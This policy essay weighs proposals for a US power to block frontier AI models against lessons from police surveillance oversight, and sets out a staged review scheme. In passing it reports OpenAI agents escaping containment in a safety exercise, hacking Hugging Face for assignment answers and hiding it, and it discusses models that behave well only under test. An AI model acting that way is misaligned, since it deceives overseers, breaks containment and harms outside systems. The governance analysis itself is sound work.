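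Congress came closest to creating a federal veto in September, when senators were negotiating a bill that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep trying (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

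Much of the argument in Congress is about preemption, a federal law that stops states from making their own rules. A bipartisan House draft would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to turn laws like California's and New York's into federal law and then preempt the states. The proposal would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

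A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Cause takes the opposite view in a letter to Senate leaders from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wants the federal government to set binding safety standards with mandatory independent audits, and wants states to remain free to go further. A weak federal law that broadly preempts state laws could leave no one in Washington or the states with the power to block a model.

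### Five answers to who should decide

The main proposals differ in how strict they are, who decides, and at what point in a model's life they decide. The first row of the table shows what would remain if Congress passed nothing.

| Proposal | Who decides | When | On what evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | The company, under pressure from the White House | Before release, or after it if Commerce steps in | The company's tests and classified government ones | A lawsuit against Commerce, if it acts |
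| Amodei's plan | A federal agency, possibly only through a court | During training, before a model helps build its successor, and at release | Risk reports, outside tests and evaluators inside the company | Fast court review |
| The Sanders–Casar bill | Congress bans superintelligence, and a new agency reviews other advanced models | Before development | What the system can do | Presumably an ordinary lawsuit |
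| Licensed private assessors | An assessor licensed by the government | Usually before release, with later checks | The assessor's tests against public standards | Presumably to the licensing body or a court |
| Rules for uses | The regulator or court for each field | When someone sells or uses a product | How the product performs in that use | The field's existing procedure |

### Amodei's plan

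Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to block AI releases, including his own company's. On 10 June, two days before the Commerce letter, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted him as writing that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed". Anthropic kept that position after losing Fable and Mythos. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

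Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published the same month. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted version would publish a review of it.

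Anthropic lists four grounds on which an agency could act against an AI company: the company has not published the required reports, the evaluator was not independent or qualified, the evaluator did not get enough time or access, or the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

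Anthropic offers several ways to prevent abuse, which lawmakers could combine. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, with a temporary order available in an emergency. It would have to treat equally capable models alike. It might also be allowed to act only on the four listed grounds, not on its own view of the risk.

The last option would give evaluators a lot of power. If a company filed all its paperwork and both it and its evaluator concluded that a model was safe, the agency's own scientists could do nothing even if they disagreed. That would protect companies from a hostile president, which is an understandable worry after June, but it would make the outcome depend on who picks the evaluator. Anthropic admits that companies might look for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Making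 that compulsory would fix much of the problem.

Anthropic's June options dealt with deployment. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A power to block training would let the government act before the developer's own staff had begun to rely on the model.

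In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for moving early because capabilities have started to improve faster than companies can make them safe. He wants to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The 60-day wait is short compared with the ten months the FDA usually allows for a standard drug application. It could be long enough for evaluators who already work inside the company to test a model for known dangers. It would be much less useful against a model that behaves well only while it is being watched, since nobody has a reliable test for that yet.

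The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours much stronger precautions, objects to the premise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to assume careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier. But he agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go beyond a federal law and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued.

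### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase means rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. An established company may welcome costly testing because new competitors can't afford the staff for it.

Anthropic does have an interest here. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf, who is no ally of Sacks, accepts that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous, and concludes that the public should stop trusting Amodei and other executives with so much power. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives can therefore support a stronger public regulator as easily as no regulator.

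The charge applies less to start-ups, because the published thresholds would exempt one that earned little and spent less than $1 billion a year on research, even if it had trained a very large model. It is stronger for mid-sized rivals that are just big enough to be covered. If every company has to wait the same 60 to 90 days between models, the company in front is also likely to stay there.

A good way to check for capture is to ask who chooses the evaluators and writes the tests. If the largest companies do, Sacks's objection is reasonable. Random assignment and public funding would weaken that objection, and Anthropic has proposed versions of both. But rejecting the plan would not remove politics from the decision, because the Commerce Department showed in June that it can stop a model without it.

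### A ban on superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules in place, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Regulators would therefore have no power to approve superintelligent AI. The new regulator would be a cabinet-level agency, MeriTalk reports. The bill has not become law.

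Sanders announced his proposed ban on superintelligent AI on 3 September, after more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment in a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions and tried to hide it. Supporters of a ban see the incident as a reason to stop before anyone builds a more capable system, because a regulator can't recall a system that has escaped.

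The difficulty is how the ban defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Frontier models already beat most people at mathematics, programming and many professional exams, so an official could plausibly decide that the ban covers models people use today. The second part of the definition, a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, fits the danger better, but that ability would be very hard to test for safely.

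A ban would therefore still require a reviewer to decide whether it covers a given model, probably before the developer had finished training the model and knew what it could do. A mistake by the reviewer would either permanently block a useful model or allow one that Congress had meant to forbid.

### Licensed private assessors

Some researchers doubt that a government agency could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better methods. The government would check the regulators' results and take away the licences of those that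 failed.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, suggested a voluntary version in which a developer that passed a licensed private body's review would get some protection from lawsuits over what its customers did with the model. That protection would give companies a reason to join, but victims would bear the losses from an assessor's mistake because they would lose the right to sue. Amodei rejects that trade and wants companies to remain liable even when they follow every rule.

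Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent for assessors paid by the companies they assess. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. When US government investigators proposed a study of a fictitious surgical gel, one of three commercial ethics boards approved the study. An assessor that depends on a few very large clients would have an even stronger reason to please them.

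Anthropic wants evaluators to disclose their funding, shareholdings and other ties to developers, and suggests paying them from a common fund. It also raises the possibility of banning staff from moving straight from an evaluator to a developer. These protections are sensible, but Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature set of independent evaluators. If only three or four organisations can assess a frontier model, the government would find it hard to revoke an evaluator's licence, because there might be nobody to take over the work. Anthropic therefore wants the government to build its own team, which could eventually supplement or replace the private evaluators.

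### Regulating uses instead of models

A different group thinks reviewing models is a mistake. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2024, when California was debating SB 1047, that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that lawmakers should regulate those products rather than the motor. On this view, the FDA should judge an AI model that reads X-rays, and a city council should decide whether its police may use a model to search video. Each already knows its field, and the developer would not have to list in advance everything its model might do.

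The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects that a well-intentioned "regulatory choke point" will become a tool of power for later administrations. It prefers the voluntary testing that CAISI already does. Companies could share a new model with the government a few weeks before release without a new law.

The June letter to Anthropic makes this a serious objection. But Commerce sent that letter when no model-licensing statute existed, so the lack of one is evidently no protection. A law with narrow grounds for refusal might have made it harder for the government to act as it did, if Congress had also stopped Commerce from using export controls to bypass it.

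Rules on how AI is used work best when someone openly offers a product to customers. A criminal who wants help with a biological weapon won't apply to a regulator, and the model's developer may be the last person able to stop him. These rules also wouldn't cover a model that causes harm before it has customers, as the OpenAI agents did at Hugging Face. Supporters of these rules can reply that laws against hacking and weapons already cover such acts, but those laws punish people afterwards, which is inadequate when the harm could kill thousands.

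The two approaches can coexist. A city can vote on whether its police use a facial recognition tool while a federal agency checks whether the underlying model can help someone make a pathogen. The case for reviewing the model itself is strongest for a few severe dangers that don't depend on who the customer is, which is roughly how Anthropic chose the four on its list.

### What the courts would require

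Congress would have to create almost any of these powers. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it ruled that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. An official who relied on a broad reading of an old statute to license AI models would have a weak legal case under both rulings.

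Freedom of speech could further limit the power to block a model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. In older cases about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the government to decide promptly, provide a quick route to a judge, and prove its case. A secret letter with no published standard would probably not meet those requirements.

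The legal risk is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate them. Timing also matters most for these models, because neither the developer nor the government can recall the weights once people have copied them onto their own computers. By contrast, Commerce could get Fable and Mythos switched off in one evening because Anthropic ran them on servers it controlled.

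## Which lessons carry over from police tools to frontier AI

Under the American surveillance ordinances, boards advise and an elected council decides whether police may use a tool. A frontier developer decides for itself unless a government intervenes. It also has more money than a police department and can move more easily, and its mistakes could affect far more people. But its reviewers need much the same things as those in Oakland or San Diego, starting with evidence they can check.

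### Money, and the freedom to leave

A council can block a police tool by refusing to pay for it, though police can sometimes avoid this by using outside money. PBS's *Communities come face-to-face with the growing power of facial recognition technology* describes a crime centre that police built mostly with grants and partnerships with companies such as Motorola. According to the ACLU, this let them avoid asking the city's elected Board of Aldermen. But the police there still depend on the city for salaries and fuel.

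No legislature votes on a frontier developer's budget. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from The Information that Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. The paper also warns that a developer ordered to stop could move the work to another country. A city police department such as Oakland's can't relocate to keep using its cameras.

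This weakens the comparison a lot. A regulator would need control over something else the developer can't do without, such as customers or computers. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could help detect an unreported training run. A developer that moved abroad would still need an enormous data centre, and would probably still want to sell in America and Europe.

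Frontier AI should be easier to oversee than police tools because it has few developers. The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A government could afford to put inspectors in all of them. Carpenter and Ezell write that drug companies have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA because they will soon need approval for another drug. Frontier developers would need approval for another model even sooner.

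### Changes after approval

A camera contract comes up for a vote once, or once a year in San Diego, but developers change their AI models all the time. Carpenter and Ezell explain that further training or a connection to new tools can give a model new abilities, which makes it hard for a regulator to say when it has become a new product. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls review before release "a moving target" for the same reason.

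Police tools can also change after they are approved, though more slowly than AI models. Seattle approved cameras for traffic use, and they were later connected to the police crime centre. The comparison with frontier models therefore holds, but a yearly review that suits cameras would be much too slow for models.

Developers also use their models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

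Kwon and Casper found that the laws leave a lot of room for interpretation here. California and New York mention internal use but don't define key words such as "extensively". Under the EU's rules, the developer judges whether a change is "material" enough to require a new assessment. Avon and Somerset Police likewise decided for itself when to consult its ethics group, which never met because the force judged that none of its models raised an ethical issue. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most of the laws it examined, "deploy" could be read to include internal use. A developer that wants to avoid review will probably read the word more narrowly.

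### What nobody can take back

San Diego's police lost access to their plate readers by noon on the day after the council's vote. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could switch it off at least as quickly, so the comparison with policing holds well for such models. It doesn't hold for models with published weights, because anyone may have a copy.

Stealing a model's weights would have the same result as publishing them. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company's failed drugs sit on a shelf and people are seldom tempted to steal them, whereas a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model at once. A model can therefore be dangerous even if its developer never releases it, and a veto that applies only to release would come too late.

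Published model weights are more like police data than police cameras, because they cannot be taken back once others have them. When Mountain View ended its Flock contract, it could not retrieve what outside agencies had already learned from its records. A council that thinks of such a contract as reversible may overlook this.

### Who can object

People who dislike licence plate readers know roughly who is at risk, and they can vote in the city that owns the cameras. San Diego's coalition kept organising for seven years. A frontier model that helped someone make a pathogen could harm people in any country, and nobody could identify those people in advance.

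The harm may also be hard to recognise. For a new drug, the FDA knows to look for liver damage and can estimate how often it will happen. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet make such estimates for the harms of frontier AI. Even people with full access can miss a warning. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July, by which time agents had broken into Hugging Face.

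Outsiders exposed most of the known cases in which police bypassed review, often by using public records laws. Those laws don't cover private developers, which is a serious weakness in the comparison. A developer's own employees are the nearest substitute for these outsiders. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that a board could act as a trusted contact for employees who want to report misconduct.

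Governments have often waited for a disaster before requiring strict review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a 1937 medicine that killed more than 100 Americans and led to a requirement for federal approval of new drugs. Cities also mostly passed surveillance ordinances after scandals. A city can usually recover from a surveillance scandal, but if the first frontier AI disaster could kill thousands, waiting for it would be reckless.

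### Evidence from the people under review

Police oversight and frontier AI are most alike in that the organisation under review produces much of the evidence. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, from the US association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), describes how police departments write the impact reports that councils rely on. Frontier developers also do most of the testing of their own models. The Institute for Security and Technology complained that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law contained far more about overriding the states than about how risk would be measured or who would assess it.

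*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites aviation as a model because the field doesn't accept a manufacturer's word that its product is safe. In practice, aviation has not always met that standard. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing did some of the regulator's checking before two crashes killed 346 people.

Frontier models are harder to test than license plate readers. A plate reader works the same way whether or not it is being audited, but developers could accidentally train a model to behave well only in tests. So logs of real use matter even more for frontier models than for police tools.

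### Designs borrowed from other fields

Some researchers want developers to bind themselves by contract to an outside board's decisions. Schuett and colleagues explain that these decisions can be binding if the company signs an agreement to follow them. Meta did this with its Oversight Board, which can reverse the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust.

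The contract should also say when the company may overrule the board. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the company's directors might need the same voting majority as the board. Axon's ethics board opposed the Taser drone trial 8–4, so under that rule Axon's directors would have needed a two-thirds vote to go ahead. But a company can always break a contract and pay the penalty, and a developer that expected to earn billions from a model might do so. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a powerful board.

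Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor inside each company, with power to stop large training runs, the release of very capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside isolated systems. The companies would pay for the supervisors through a common fund. The power to stop training or release would take effect only after enough companies had signed, so that the first to sign wouldn't fall behind. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the idea. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that only a law can bind companies that refuse to sign.

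*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out what such a law might require, adapting the process by which American regulators certify aircraft. An agency would have to approve a model at several points between planning and release. Before training, the developer would have to predict how capable the model will be at set points during training. If the model turned out far more capable than predicted, the agency could pause the run. Police impact reports would be much more useful if they had to include similar predictions, such as how many stolen cars a plate reader will find in its first six months.

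Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful about copying the FDA's approach, which they define as required testing combined with a veto. They think each strengthens the other, since companies test more carefully when the result decides whether they can sell. But the approach depends on knowing what to test for. The FDA also has trouble once a drug is on sale. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

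### One model, from training to update

Suppose Congress has created an agency with the power to approve or block AI models, and a developer plans a model more capable than any it has released. Independent evaluators inside the company advise the agency. No such agency exists, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, could try to pass AI legislation despite a cool response from the White House.

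The head of the agency may overrule the evaluators, but must publish the decision and the reasons under their own name. The company can ask a court to overrule the agency and gets a quick hearing. The other rules change from stage to stage.

| Stage | Failure known from policing | What triggers review | Who holds the evidence | If the agency misses its deadline | Penalty for going ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
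| Training | Oakland residents learned of a camera project after work had begun | A planned run above a set amount of computing | The agency, with records from the data centre | Training may start but must stop at the first checkpoint | The company must stop the run and lock away the model |
| Internal use | Avon and Somerset's ethics group never met | Access to the internet, company code or the training of other models | Evaluators, with their own copy of the logs | The model stays isolated | A fine and no new internal uses |
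| Limited release | San Francisco's police drones multiplied before a vote | The first user outside the company, even on a free trial | The agency, with reports direct from customers | Access ends | Customers lose access and the company pays a fine |
| Public release | San Diego's board had to review plate readers with no named supplier | General sale, or publication of the weights | Evaluators, who test the final version themselves | No release | Withdrawal and a fine based on worldwide revenue |
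| Update | A search setting opened Mountain View's data to outsiders | A new ability, tool or data source, or weaker safeguards | Evaluators, who run the same tests on every version | The old version stays in use | A return to the last approved version |

Whether a regulator's silence counts as approval should depend on whether the step can be stopped or undone later. If the FDA misses its deadline, a company can begin a drug trial but can't sell the drug. Training in an isolated system is more like the trial, since the agency can still stop it at a checkpoint, when the company saves and tests a copy of the unfinished model. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so silence should never count as permission to do it.

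The amount of computing used in a training run is a reasonable trigger for review because a data centre's records can confirm it. *Certified Safe* sets the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so the agency should also be able to review smaller runs that look unusually capable. Waiting until release to review a model would be too late. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

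For internal use, the trigger for review has to be a fact that the developer can't dispute, such as whether a model can reach the internet, rather than a matter of opinion, such as whether staff use it "extensively". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose what an internal model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards it has and who is responsible for it. Evaluators could check much of this against the logs.

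The company may also have an emergency, such as attackers exploiting a flaw that only the new model can find. In Oakland, the police themselves decide what counts as an emergency. For a frontier model, an evaluator working at the company could immediately approve a limited use, which the agency would have to confirm within 24 hours. Until then, the model should stay off the internet, because the agency couldn't undo what the model had done there by refusing later.

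A limited release needs an end date, because without one the developer would benefit from delay, as San Francisco's police do under Proposition E. If customers' access ended automatically after 90 days, the developer would have a good reason to send the agency complete records before then.

For public releases, the agency's review period should start only when the evaluators confirm that they have everything they need. Otherwise a company could submit incomplete information and wait for the period to run out, much as San Diego's police left some of their board's questions unanswered. Delays by the agency would also be unfair to the company, so the company could ask a court to order a decision by a certain date, but it would not get automatic approval.

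Developers sometimes block their own models. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). An agency's veto would have added nothing in that case, but it matters when a developer wants to release a model that evaluators consider unsafe.

For updates, Anthropic has proposed requiring a new public report when a model is "materially more capable" than the company's earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. Someone still has to define "materially," and the agency could do so by setting numerical limits on a fixed group of tests. Evaluators should compare each version with the last one that had a full review, because small changes could otherwise add up unnoticed, as they did with the artificial hip.

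Reviewers could not keep up if they had to review every update in full. If a company released a new version every month and a full review took 60 days, one team could review only about six of the year's twelve updates. If only updates that crossed a limit needed a full review, and one in four did, the team would have three reviews a year, which would take about 180 days. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each model took to build and to check, which would show whether reviewers were falling behind.

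The agency would also need to change its tests quickly. A US agency normally needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions, and this takes months, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). Congress would have to write an exemption into the law.

### Why the police record could mislead

The best argument against applying lessons from police oversight to AI is that surveillance ordinances restrain the government, while approval power over AI would let the government restrain private companies. If Oakland's council wrongly refuses a camera, the police lose a tool, but a company could lose its business if a federal agency refuses its model because the company annoyed the president. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an AI regulator modelled on the FDA to punish companies that are out of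 political favour, and thinks the risk is especially high for a product people use to express themselves.

None of the police boards in the record had a veto either, so we can't use it to estimate how often an outside body with approval power would refuse a frontier model, or how often it would be right. Fear of immigration enforcement also decided several of the council votes, and that has little to do with whether a model can help make a pathogen.

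I think this argument is right about the limits of the evidence. Nobody should use San Diego's votes to predict what an AI regulator would do. But the police cases are useful for finding weak points in a procedure, because many of those weak points have little to do with cameras. An agency that lets the developer decide when review applies will have the same problem as Avon and Somerset's ethics group, and reviewers without logs will have the same problem as Oakland's commission. The FDA has made some similar mistakes with drugs and medical devices, which suggests that these mistakes aren't limited to policing.

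Officials could use the power to block AI models to punish a company for political reasons. That risk is a reason to copy the openness of the police boards and councils rather than the secrecy of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. An agency would find it harder to single out a company if it had to publish its reasons and treat equally capable models alike, though a determined president could still try.

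Experience with reviewing police tools doesn't show how to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, or how to catch a model that behaves well only in tests. Some of the other lessons can be tested before Congress gives anyone a veto. Evaluators could rehearse by taking a model already on sale through all five stages, with a known fault hidden in one version. They would learn how long each review takes, which logs are missing and whether they can find the fault.
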